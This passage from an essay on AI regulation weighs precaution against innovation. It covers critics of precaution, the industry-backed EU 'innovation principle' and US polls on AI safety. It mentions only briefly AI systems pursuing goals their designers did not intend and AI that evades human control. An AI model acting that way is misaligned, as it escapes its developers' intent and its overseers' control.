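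Sunstein's psychological account therefore explains why people may apply too much or too little precaution, but it does not show that they should never apply it. The Commission's requirement for a scientific evaluation partly guards against these errors. But the Commission also tells decision-makers to consider public concern, which a frightening story can affect as much as evidence can.

### Permission by default

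Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) treats the initial legal default as the crucial choice. He favours "permissionless innovation". Under the definition Kaivanto quotes, people may experiment with a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and society can deal with any problems later. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that a precautionary default would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

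The contrast with Europe is less sharp than this suggests, because EU law also permits most products by default. Thierer would stop some technologies too, and he and the supporters of precaution disagree mainly about how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives his threshold as a "concrete, near-term threat". Regulators who applied that test to halocarbons in 1974 would probably have waited, since the damage was still a scientific hypothesis.

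Dealing with problems after they appear works well when they can still be fixed. A faulty app can be withdrawn, and its developers may learn something that no advance review would have found. RECIPES describes a harder case, the "dilemma of control", in which nobody has the evidence to justify changing a technology early on, and by the time the evidence appears, society may depend on the technology too much to change course.

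RECIPES therefore proposes using precaution as a "compass" as well as a safeguard. Governments would fund research into possible harms, compare alternative designs and consult the people affected while a technology was still easy to change. This is a version of the compatibility frame, since it aims to redirect innovation rather than reduce it. The project drew on nine case studies and a year of consultation, but it offers recommendations and doesn't measure whether steering technologies this way made them safer or delayed them. It does show that precaution needn't mean requiring permission, since a government can fund risk research without stopping anyone from selling a product.

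Thierer (2023) does address catastrophic risk in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, which recommends continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. But talks and voluntary norms would do little about a developer who refused to follow them.

### A critic of EU practice

In *How the EU strangles innovation*, Durodié (2024) argues that the EU should drop the precautionary principle entirely. His publisher, MCC Brussels, is a think tank belonging to Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Hungarian college that received large shareholdings from Viktor Orbán's government. He reports that 135 EU legal acts directly invoked the principle over about 20 years. He argues that officials rarely carry out the reviews that are supposed to follow, so rules only get stricter.

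The counts don't show a steady rise. A table Durodié reproduces lists 70 references to the principle from 2000 to 2009 and 59 from 2010 to 2019. He answers that legislators often apply precaution without naming it, and cites a study of 15 environmental measures in which almost half lacked an explicit reference. That is a fair point, but it also makes the 135 acts poor evidence of how far precaution has spread.

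His complaint about review is stronger. The Commission set no deadline for review, and a measure can stay in force for as long as the science is incomplete and the risk seems too high. Gravey and Jordan's count of EU environmental reforms, in which cuts were the rarest outcome, also supports his complaint. Legislators could fix the problem without abandoning the principle by giving precautionary rules an expiry date.

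Durodié's main example is glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. He says activists confuse a hazard classification, which means a substance could cause harm, with the probability that it will. Yet in November 2023 the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years with new restrictions, and the following June it rejected environmental groups' request to review that decision. Durodié also cites Sri Lanka as a warning, saying it banned glyphosate in 2015 and had to reverse the ban in 2018 because of the damage the ban caused. This is good evidence that blocking a useful product can do harm, but it also shows that a government can undo a precautionary rule.

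Durodié also writes that precaution can justify any course of action and that it "consistently acts in a single direction". These claims are hard to reconcile. If the principle can justify anything, its effects depend on the people using it, and clearer conditions for applying it might improve those effects.

### The dispute over AI

In September 2025, Thierer told a House subcommittee not to let "European-style regulation" reach the United States, and warned that paperwork favours companies with the resources to get through it (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). That May he had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, which he said would give innovators "some breathing space" (R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The moratorium would have applied his default to the states by stopping them from regulating before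 Congress had decided what to do.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues for precaution. He recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He reports that most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. He accepts that this is a rough estimate, but argues that regulators have acted on rough estimates before, in climate policy and pandemics. People can also estimate parts of the risk from experience, for example by looking at how often existing AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend. In August 2026, a Fortune opinion piece, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, used the argument from uncertainty to call for federal rules.

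Maximin clearly favors one option only if the other has a worse worst case. Winter and Bullock question whether this is true of AI. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This brings back Sunstein's paralysis problem, since both regulating and not regulating could lead to catastrophe. Winter and Bullock add that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research.

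These objections are strongest against a long halt to AI development. A short test before release would give up few of the benefits that Winter and Bullock describe, and it could find a dangerous fault regardless of what other countries were doing. Winter and Bullock also prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That is reasonable for most inventions, but the record includes only technologies that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about one that could kill everyone. They concede that a hands-off approach to private ownership of nuclear weapons would be hard to defend.

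Tokson and Thierer disagree more about principle than about the policies they discuss. Tokson gave SB 1047 as an example of a good first step and described it as basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models. Winter and Bullock report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the version of precaution that weighs the downsides of regulating against those of failing to regulate. Thierer may still be right that particular European rules create too much paperwork, but he would have to show that for each rule.

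### Which critiques succeed

Sunstein's paralysis argument defeats precaution as a command to avoid every plausible risk, but none of the critics refutes the weaker principle that regulators may act before they have proof. The losses from delay and the bias towards visible harms are reasons to compare, before acting, the harm from needless regulation with the harm from leaving a real risk unregulated. Durodié's evidence is a reason to set a date for review. Thierer's default is the better starting point only where people can repair the damage afterwards.

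By this reasoning, disclosure duties and short tests before release are fairly easy to defend for AI. An indefinite ban is much harder to defend, because its supporters have to show that the danger outweighs all the benefits the ban would prevent, including AI's possible uses against other catastrophes. Licensing falls somewhere between, depending on whether a developer has to pass defined tests or prove that nothing will go wrong.

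Opponents don't always make these distinctions. In a white paper on AI policy in the United States and Britain, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir argued that some policymakers present precaution as little different from opposition to technology (Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*). Legislators who come to see a disclosure law that way may reject it because of an argument that only works against a ban.

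## How the innovation principle entered EU law-making

In October 2013 the chief executives of 12 multinationals wrote to the presidents of the European Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament to propose the "innovation principle" as a standard check on new legislation. The check would make considering a common objection to safety rules a routine part of drafting them. The companies that complained most about European precaution mostly asked the EU to add this second principle rather than abandon precaution.

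### The proposal and its backers

The principle came from the European Risk Forum, a Brussels group that calls itself a not-for-profit think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls it a lobby platform for heavily regulated industries. The forum began in the late 1990s as a working group of another think tank, and British American Tobacco took part from the start. Its members have included the chemical companies BASF, Bayer and Dow, the oil company Chevron and, until 2018, two tobacco companies.

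Renda and Simonelli (2019), in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*, an evaluation for the Commission, quote the chief executives' main complaint in the letter, that regulators were replacing a balance between precaution and proportion with "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle". Kurt Bock, then head of BASF, repeated the argument in January 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?*, but he explicitly targeted only "precautionary legislation".

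In November 2014 a larger group of 22 chief executives wrote to the new Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker. Their companies spent €30 billion a year on innovation and employed 1.5 million people. Leonard (2016), in *The Innovation Principle*, took this breadth of support as proof that the concerns were "serious and systemic". Their support shows that large companies in several industries shared the complaint, but these companies also stood to gain from lighter rules, so their agreement is weak evidence that the complaint was right.

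### From a letter to an official tool

On 22 June 2015 the European Risk Forum and two of Europe's main business associations published a joint position asking EU institutions to check every initiative against an "innovation checklist". The same day Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, asked in a speech how to base regulation "on an innovation principle as well as a precautionary principle". That December a Commission staff paper used the term "innovation principle", and its only source for the term was the joint position.

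The Netherlands chaired meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2016 and wanted innovation to be a theme. Its officials held a conference with the three business groups in January. In April, officials from other countries turned out to know little about the innovation principle, so the groups arranged a breakfast to explain it. Ministers endorsed it in May. Some governments had wanted the text to make clear that the precautionary principle kept its authority, but others objected. They settled on a footnote in which "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle".

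A month later the Commission's in-house think tank published a note supporting the principle and suggesting that the EU treaties already implied it. In 2017 the Commission's research department set up a task force, which wrote a tool for officials to use when they prepare laws. The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* gives the current definition. The wording changed along the way:

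| Version | What officials should do about effects on innovation |
|---|---|
| European Risk Forum, 2013 | Assess and address them |
| EU ministers, May 2016 | Take them into account |
| Commission think tank, June 2016 | Fully assess them |
| Commission, current | Consider them while upholding Europe's "rigorous standards" |

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the early versions to show that the EU had copied industry's text. The wording is very similar, but the later versions leave out the word "addressed". Without it, officials only have to assess a harm to innovation, so they can record the harm and still propose the rule without doing anything about it.

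The framing also changed. The chief executives had presented precaution and innovation as competing claims that regulators were balancing badly, which is close to a trade-off frame. The Commission used a compatibility frame, presenting the principle as a way to design rules that protect people and encourage useful innovation. This probably made it easier for governments that valued precaution to accept a check on regulation. In most of the American cases, sponsors used the same frame to win acceptance for a safety rule.

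Academic work also influenced the Commission. A 2014 study for its research department, by Jacques Pelkmans and Andrea Renda, argued that regulation's effect on innovation depends on design and timing, and largely rejected the idea that regulation is an obstacle. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) credits this line of research with steering the principle away from the deregulation industry had wanted and towards guidance on better rules. Renda co-wrote the 2014 study and both evaluations for the department that runs the tool, so he is not a disinterested source, though both evaluations are quite critical of how the Commission has used it.

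### The Horizon Europe dispute

Until 2018, the innovation principle had appeared only in policy papers. That year the Commission mentioned it twice in its draft law for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Before the European Parliament's plenary vote on the draft law in December 2018, Corporate Europe Observatory and Parliament's Greens/EFA group urged members to reject the principle.

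The final regulation of April 2021 kept the innovation principle despite efforts to remove it. *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (Reins and Ala-Lahti, 2025, *Journal of Environmental Law*) quotes recital 6, which provides that activities supported by the programme should, "where relevant", make use of and inspire innovation-friendly regulation, "in line with the innovation principle".

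Because this sentence is in a recital, it does not oblige anyone to apply the principle. Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law and can help a court interpret its articles, but they create no duties of their own. The sentence is also about EU-funded research projects. It does not tell officials to screen a chemicals or AI law for harm to innovation, and a company could not use it to overturn a ban.

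The precautionary principle has a much firmer legal basis than the innovation principle, because the EU treaties require environmental policy to rest on it. A principle can become law without being in the treaties. The EU's top court applied proportionality, the rule that a measure must not go further than its aim requires, before governments wrote it into a treaty. But no court has recognised the innovation principle in this way, and Reins and Ala-Lahti argue that mentions in policy documents are not enough to make it law.

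Geert van Calster, a law professor at Leuven, thought repetition was the industry's strategy. He told Dutch journalists that "the more documents you can get it included in," the more people would believe it was a principle. The principle has since spread unevenly. The Commission cited it in a 2021 recommendation on energy efficiency but left it out of its 2022 innovation agenda, and attempts to put it into French and German law failed. The Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, an EU law to increase clean-technology manufacturing, calls for officials to apply the principle when they prepare or revise any policy. The Commission had prepared that act without a formal impact assessment, the stage at which officials would normally apply the principle.

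### How it works inside an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a study in which the Commission compares several ways of dealing with a problem, including doing nothing, before it proposes a law. Officials follow a manual called the Better Regulation Toolbox. The innovation principle is in its Tool #22, which was originally Tool #21. The tool has four steps:

1. **Consultation.** Officials ask the public and companies about innovation and emerging technologies. The Commission warns them that new companies may be missing from the replies.
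2. **Impacts.** They estimate how each option would affect research, investment and new products, for large companies as well as start-ups. They use numbers where they can and descriptions where they can't.
3. **Design.** They check whether the rule is flexible, what compliance would cost, whether companies can tell what the law requires, whether the deadlines are realistic, and whether the rule would apply in the same way across the EU.
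4. **Alternatives.** They consider other kinds of rule. One is a sunset clause, which makes a provision expire unless legislators renew it. Others set a required result without prescribing a method, or allow supervised experiments.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, then gives an opinion. After the Commission makes its proposal, the Parliament and the governments can amend it. Later evaluations are supposed to check whether the law harmed innovation.

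Suppose officials are considering independent safety tests for a new kind of product. In the consultation, small companies say the tests would delay each product by six months. Officials then compare this option with letting companies test their own products, and they may drop independent testing. Or they may keep it but soften it, by giving small companies more time or making the requirement expire after five years. Dropping it does more to narrow the range of rules, because the Parliament would receive a proposal without the stricter option.

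The tool can also lead to stricter rules. It includes the "top-runner" approach, in which officials push companies to innovate by raising a standard as the best available technology improves. Reins and Ala-Lahti compare this with the EU's law on industrial pollution. Since its 2024 revision, that law has normally required authorities to set emission limits at the strictest level that the best available techniques can achieve. Companies can get exemptions of up to 30 months to test emerging techniques.

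Officials do not have to use Tool #22, and it sets no limit on how much a rule may burden innovators. It is therefore much weaker than a test that rejects any rule that slows innovation.

### The case for and against the principle

Supporters say that the principle complements precaution. Leonard wanted policymakers to recognise "societal and environmental needs for precaution" as well as the need for innovation. Bock wrote that where there is "real danger and unacceptable risk, precautionary considerations should be uppermost". This limited concession leaves open whether precaution or innovation should come first while the danger is still uncertain.

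Bock made a better point when he complained that the Commission was reluctant to decide on applications for genetically modified crops, and that the resulting uncertainty discouraged investment. Officials could remove that uncertainty without lowering a safety standard by deciding promptly, even if they refused the application.

Britain's Chemical Industries Association argues that without the principle, officials systematically consider only health and the environment. This is doubtful, because the current Toolbox has separate tools on competitiveness, small companies and competition. The Commission's conditions for using precaution also call for comparing costs and benefits.

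Opponents first object that the principle does not define "innovation". Corporate Europe Observatory argues that any company can therefore say that a rule would harm innovation. At a European Risk Forum event in 2017, pesticide companies complained about the blacklisting of substances that were "considered innovative", judged by the number of patents, or "indispensable/useful". Under such broad criteria, the principle would also protect old products. The *Oslo Manual*'s statistical definition would exclude many of these because it requires something new or significantly improved.

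The second objection is about timing. Greens/EFA warns in *The “innovation principle” is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry* that officials would apply the principle before a draft reached the Parliament or the governments, so protective measures could disappear without a public debate. European trade unions called the principle a potential "torpedo". The timing objection is the opponents' most convincing argument, because elected politicians can restore a provision more easily when they know that officials removed it. But it applies to everything in an impact assessment, including the environmental effects that the Greens want officials to examine. Publishing the rejected options, with reasons, would answer much of the objection.

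### What the internal documents show

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Commission records through freedom of information requests, and Dutch officials gave it a written account of their part in the process. According to the records, the European Risk Forum told the Commission's research department at a March 2015 meeting that laws such as REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, should "trigger" the principle because they stigmatise certain products. Other lobbying documents named the rules on pesticides, novel foods and pharmaceuticals. This focus on particular laws undercuts the claim that the principle was only about improving law in general.

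The documents also show unusually close contact between lobbyists and the research department. One lobbyist congratulated the department on its "pioneering contribution" after it put the principle into the 2015 staff paper. The forum's chair said that tobacco companies had no part in promoting the principle, but British American Tobacco was listed as a participant in at least one meeting with the department about it. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the industry's 2015 checklist and the Commission's tool had substantial elements in common, including lower compliance costs, flexible rules and sunset clauses.

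They do not show that officials weakened a particular rule because of the principle, and they do not establish why officials adopted it. The Dutch officials said they wanted growth, jobs and solutions to social problems, and a government can want those things while accepting a lobbyist's wording. Overlap between the checklists is also weak evidence of intent, since civil servants had other reasons to care about compliance costs. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reports that the industry struggled to prove to the Commission that regulation was holding innovation back.

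Renda and Simonelli found "no concrete evidence" that a plan to reduce regulation had inspired the innovation principle. They based this on Commission documents and interviews with EU officials, who would have had little reason to admit to such a plan. Both their account and the lobbying records could be right, because their finding is about the EU's motives and the records are about the industry's.

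### Is a separate principle necessary?

In *Does the precautionary principle need to be supplemented?* (2019), the ECNH, Switzerland's federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, argues that the demand to weigh precaution against innovation comes from misunderstanding precaution as hostile to innovation and as a way of evaluating risks.

The committee reserves precaution for cases in which serious harm is possible but nobody knows how likely it is. For example, a new pesticide might cause €100 million of damage. The expected loss is €1 million if the chance of damage is 1%, and €50 million if it is 50%. Until researchers narrow down the probability, officials cannot compare the expected loss with the expected benefit, which may be just as uncertain. The committee concludes that officials should limit the possible harm while they collect evidence about both. Once they know the probabilities,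 they can weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit, which is no longer precaution.

This is a good reply to the chief executives, who wanted regulators to strike a balance before they had the numbers. It is less effective against Tool #22, which officials can use for any law, including laws on well-understood risks. The committee accepts that sunset clauses and experimental rules may be compatible with precaution. It also accepts that some useful products will reach the market later, a drawback that supporters of the principle would stress.

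Reins and Ala-Lahti ask whether innovation, precaution and sustainable development form a "false trichotomy", and argue on legal grounds that the innovation principle is superfluous. The treaties already commit the EU to sustainable development, which has economic as well as social and environmental aims, and the same treaty article requires it to promote scientific and technological advance. Precaution already governs how new products reach the market. Under REACH, for example, a company that supplies no safety data cannot sell its chemical. On this view, legislators who want responsible innovation should apply these two principles better.

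They also think a third principle could do harm. A sunset clause might remove a protection before anyone understands the technology's effects. Companies that regulators leave out of an experiment might sue because their competitors got an advantage. Officials can hardly judge how a law will affect inventions that do not exist yet. This last problem is serious, but it also affects precaution, which requires officials to judge harms that have not happened.

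Their case that the principle is legally redundant is strong. The principle could still be useful in practice, because a checklist can remind officials of an aim they already have but tend to forget. Whether it has done so depends on how officials have used it.

### Has it changed any rule?

Neither of the Commission's evaluations identifies a rule that would have been different without the innovation principle. Corporate Europe Observatory and the Greens do not name one either, and their 2018 warnings were mostly about what might happen.

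In 2019 Renda and Simonelli checked ten legislative proposals in which they expected officials to have used the tool. Eight impact assessments discussed effects on innovation, mostly without numbers, and five proposals included flexible provisions. None used sunset or experimentation clauses. For the proposal on comparing the value of new medicines and other health technologies, officials wrote the first assessment in 2016, before the current tool existed. Renda and Simonelli concluded that the principle had had a limited effect on EU law.

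Renda and colleagues examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, using AI systems to help code them, and judged innovation relevant to about two-thirds. Only one assessment cited the tool, and two others named the innovation principle. Just 40, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, compared with the 35% that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reported for 2017 and 2018. Different counting methods may explain part of that fall. The board criticised how officials handled matters relevant to innovation in 54 of the assessments, but it never mentioned the principle.

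The impact assessment for the EU's AI Act was the one that cited the tool, which makes that law the best candidate for a real effect. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained several features that the tool recommends. Regulators could update lists of high-risk uses without passing a new law, small companies would pay lower fees, and developers could test systems in supervised sandboxes, though they would still have to obey the law. But the Commission had already made innovation a central aim in its 2020 policy paper on AI. Andrea Renda and colleagues accept that officials would have measured the AI Act's effects on innovation even without a dedicated principle. Renda led the outside study behind the impact assessment, so he was well placed to identify a provision that came from the principle, but the evaluation does not name one.

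In a case study of renewable energy auctions, Renda and colleagues say that the innovation principle "appears to have had an indirect influence". Their evidence is that the rules, which include special auctions for new technologies, fit the principle's aims. The Commission did no impact assessment for those rules, and none of the 121 responses to its consultation mentioned the principle. Officials could have written the same rules just because they wanted more renewable energy.

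These results count against the idea that the formal principle has narrowed EU law much, but they could miss some of its effects. A strict rule that officials abandoned before starting an impact assessment would not be among the 219. The principle could also have changed how officials think without their citing it, which a search for its name would miss.

Concern for innovation enters EU law-making in other ways. In 2023 the Commission added a "competitiveness check", which covers innovation, costs, small companies and international competition. Officials applied it in 29 of the 80 assessments that followed. The Commission can also skip the assessment, even for proposals it promotes as good for innovation. It did so for the Digital Omnibus, its proposals to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act.

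## What polls show when safety is set against innovation

When pollsters make Americans choose between AI safety and faster innovation, most choose safety. Pollsters with different sponsors and methods have all found this, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Few of the questions describe a specific rule.

### The forced choices

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked respondents to choose between two options. The government could keep its AI safety and data security rules even if that slowed AI development, or it could develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The sponsor had no obvious interest in that answer.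 But the wording may have increased support for the rules by presenting them as something the country already had and could lose. The United States had few federal rules specific to AI safety at the time.

Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers use, trust and training but gives no new figure for the choice between safety rules and faster development.

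Fox News (2026) found the same majority with a vaguer question. In May 2026, 80% of registered voters wanted AI regulation to put protecting the public interest first, and 19% preferred promoting innovation. Few people would oppose the public interest in the abstract. A firmer option drew a smaller majority in a Rutgers University survey that summer. According to its report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted AI "strictly regulated" because of its risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

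Opponents of regulation often warn that it would let China take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters in a survey by the polling company Change Research wanted stricter rules even if that happened, though he gives no percentages. Balara (2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll that also set caution against competition with China.

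| Poll | Date and sample | Safety option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, for Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
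| Swartz, for Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Keep the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Rutgers | July 2026, 5,154 adults | Strict regulation because of risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

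The Rutgers figure may be lower because of the word "strictly" or because of the sampling method. Fox News drew names at random from a national voter file, while Rutgers used an online sample without random selection.

The two Fox News polls suggest that voters' answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour caution over staying ahead of China. But in May, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. Young voters may care more about new technology than about beating China, although opinion could have shifted between the two polls.

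### People who want both

All these questions use a trade-off frame. Someone who thinks the country can have both safety and innovation has no way to say so.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, avoided this problem in September 2026 by asking 2,140 adults to rate each goal separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, far more than the 19% who put it first in the Fox News poll. At least three in ten must therefore have rated both goals highly. Similarly, 79% of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held that view and also chose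 rules over speed.

These people are a natural audience for the compatibility frame, but none of these pollsters published a breakdown of their views on costly duties such as audits and licensing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the same AP-NORC sample thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Many people who value innovation must therefore be content with its current pace or want it to slow down.

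The evidence is thinner outside the United States. In April 2025 AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, asked 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States to pick three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Respondents never chose between safety and innovation, so AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) does not always fit its headline. Human rights came first in every country, and innovation was also fairly popular in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Respondents generally disagreed that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, but they wanted governments to regulate only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent.

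### The Maryland consultation

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people before asking for their opinion, because respondents to an ordinary poll may never have heard the case against a rule. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025 it asked 1,202 adults about a proposal to test AI that makes important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent tester would check each new program for legal compliance, security and bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

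Respondents first read five arguments for the proposal and five against it. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. The table gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument for the tests | Convincing | Argument against the tests | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
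| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | It should wait for clear evidence, since caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | Industry can test its own products faster | 64% |
| Faulty AI has already led states to accuse people wrongly of fraud | 84% | The law already holds companies liable for harm | 62% |
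| Companies have used AI to exploit their customers | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| AI can treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

A majority found each of the five opposing arguments convincing, but the one about innovation was among the weakest. More people found the argument about biased officials convincing. After reading all the arguments, 79% supported the tests and 20% opposed them. So at least 39% of respondents must have found the innovation argument convincing and still supported the tests. In Chong and Druckman's terms, they could accept that the tests would slow innovation but give safety more weight.

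The party results also suggest that the innovation argument had little influence on respondents' final answers. Republicans were the most likely to find it convincing (65%), but they also supported the tests most (84%). Independents were the least likely to find it convincing (53%), yet only 63% of them supported the tests. Nearly half of independents had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments, so unfamiliarity may explain their lower support better than concern for innovation does.

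One of the most convincing arguments for the tests was that caution is needed "even if it means slowing down some innovation", and that it would strengthen confidence in American AI products. The first part concedes a trade-off, while the second is a compatibility frame. The survey can't separate their effects, so the result is only weak evidence that supporters of a safety rule don't need to promise that it won't harm innovation.

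Some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9% of respondents supported tests that they found no better than tolerable. Overall support changed little from 2024, when 81% supported the same idea, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2025, 78% also supported government audits of decision-making AI already in use, and 74% supported making companies disclose how they had trained it if the government asked.

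The consultation had no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so it can't show whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Respondents came from panels of people who sign up to take online surveys, and the questionnaire compared AI tests with drug tests before presenting the case against AI tests. The proposal also resembled the duties on employers in Texas's original bill more than the frontier model rules in California's SB 53. People who want a check on software that rejects loan applications may not want a check that delays a more capable model.

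### Eight questions about oversight

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, ran a poll that asked about the most advanced models. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), a press release about an earlier poll, the institute announced that voters "want lawmakers to act". But it publishes its full questions, so readers can judge the wording.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 59 to 78% of 1,007 likely voters supported federal oversight across eight questions. Support was highest when the choice was between mandatory "guardrails" and no regulation. The guardrails option mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and neither option mentioned slower innovation, even though the institute says its central questions included the case against regulation. Support was lowest on a question about letting government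 experts test models for national security risks. That question did include critics' warnings about government influence and slower AI development.

Support didn't fall steadily as the rules became stricter. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% of respondents supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, although respondents were told that opponents expected it to slow innovation. That is 12 points more than supported the government testing already under way with companies' cooperation. But in the published order, the bill came after questions about losing control of AI and its use in bioweapons, which may have made respondents think more about danger.

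The 19-point range across the eight questions mixes the effects of policy, wording and order, because the questions describe different policies and were not part of an experiment on wording. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different versions of a question, but the eight were not among them. The toplines mark questions that only some respondents saw, and none of the eight is marked. Detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) also show that at least 1,005 people answered each question from number 17 onwards, including two of the eight.

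### What a middle option changes

The institute's most useful questions kept one option almost unchanged and varied the alternative. They were about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and about new data centres in the respondent's community.

| Choice | Advanced AI | Local data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no AI rules | 63% to 17% | 57% to 21% |
| Ban or safeguards | 21% to 66% | 38% to 47% |
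| Safeguards or no AI rules | 78% to 8% | 73% to 6% |

When the alternative to a ban included safeguards, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38%, and support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21%.

These results can occur without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who prefers safeguards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, will choose the ban whenever safeguards aren't an option. At least 42% of respondents must have chosen the ban on advanced AI when the alternative was no regulation, but not when it was safeguards. Majority support for a ban in a poll may therefore reflect dislike of having no rules.

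The same applies when politicians decide which bills to put to a vote. The sponsor of a moderate bill can point to polls in which respondents prefer safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. If the legislature would otherwise pass nothing, the bill makes more regulation feasible. If it might otherwise have passed a stricter bill, the moderate one could take away support that the stricter one needed. But "safeguards" can mean a published safety plan or a demanding set of tests, so respondents who chose them may have had quite different laws in mind.

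It also isn't clear that safety rules won people over in the data centre poll, because the safeguards included transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. Rules for AI systems wouldn't make a nearby data centre quieter or reduce its electricity use. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes the regulated data centre as having majority support, but only 47% chose it over a ban.

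Asking about a data centre on its own gives a result close to the institute's higher figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of adult citizens opposed one near their home that summer. Many of them might accept one on better terms, but the question offered no alternative, so it can't show how many.

### Trade-offs that people resist

The AI governance nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 people in early 2026 to find the point at which support drops, as Axios reports in *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then judged them again with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between competing positions.

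Mentioning a drawback made little difference when people rated how important safeguards were. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% still considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of accountability even if companies faced liability risks. But people can rate everything as important, and the majorities shrank when respondents had to choose between options. When no drawback was stated, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, until researchers understood the risks better. Only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% preferred full American control. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up control.

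Fathom concludes that people don't want safeguards at the cost of speed, control or American leadership. The polls support this better for control than for speed. Fathom's own respondents accepted slower innovation, and the Change Research and Fox News majorities held despite a warning about China. Several polls found less support for working with other countries. Voters in the Fox News poll split 51% to 49% on it, and 55% backed shared international standards in the AI Policy Institute's polling, the lowest support for any safety measure it asked respondents to support or oppose.

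Support for strict rules is less clear on child safety. In the Axios account, 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children were safe before use, but the public was split when Fathom offered faster release with continued monitoring as the alternative. That split casts some doubt on the large majorities for testing in other polls, where the alternative was often voluntary review or no regulation. A company that opposed tests before release would probably propose monitoring instead, and legislators would then have to choose between two safety measures.

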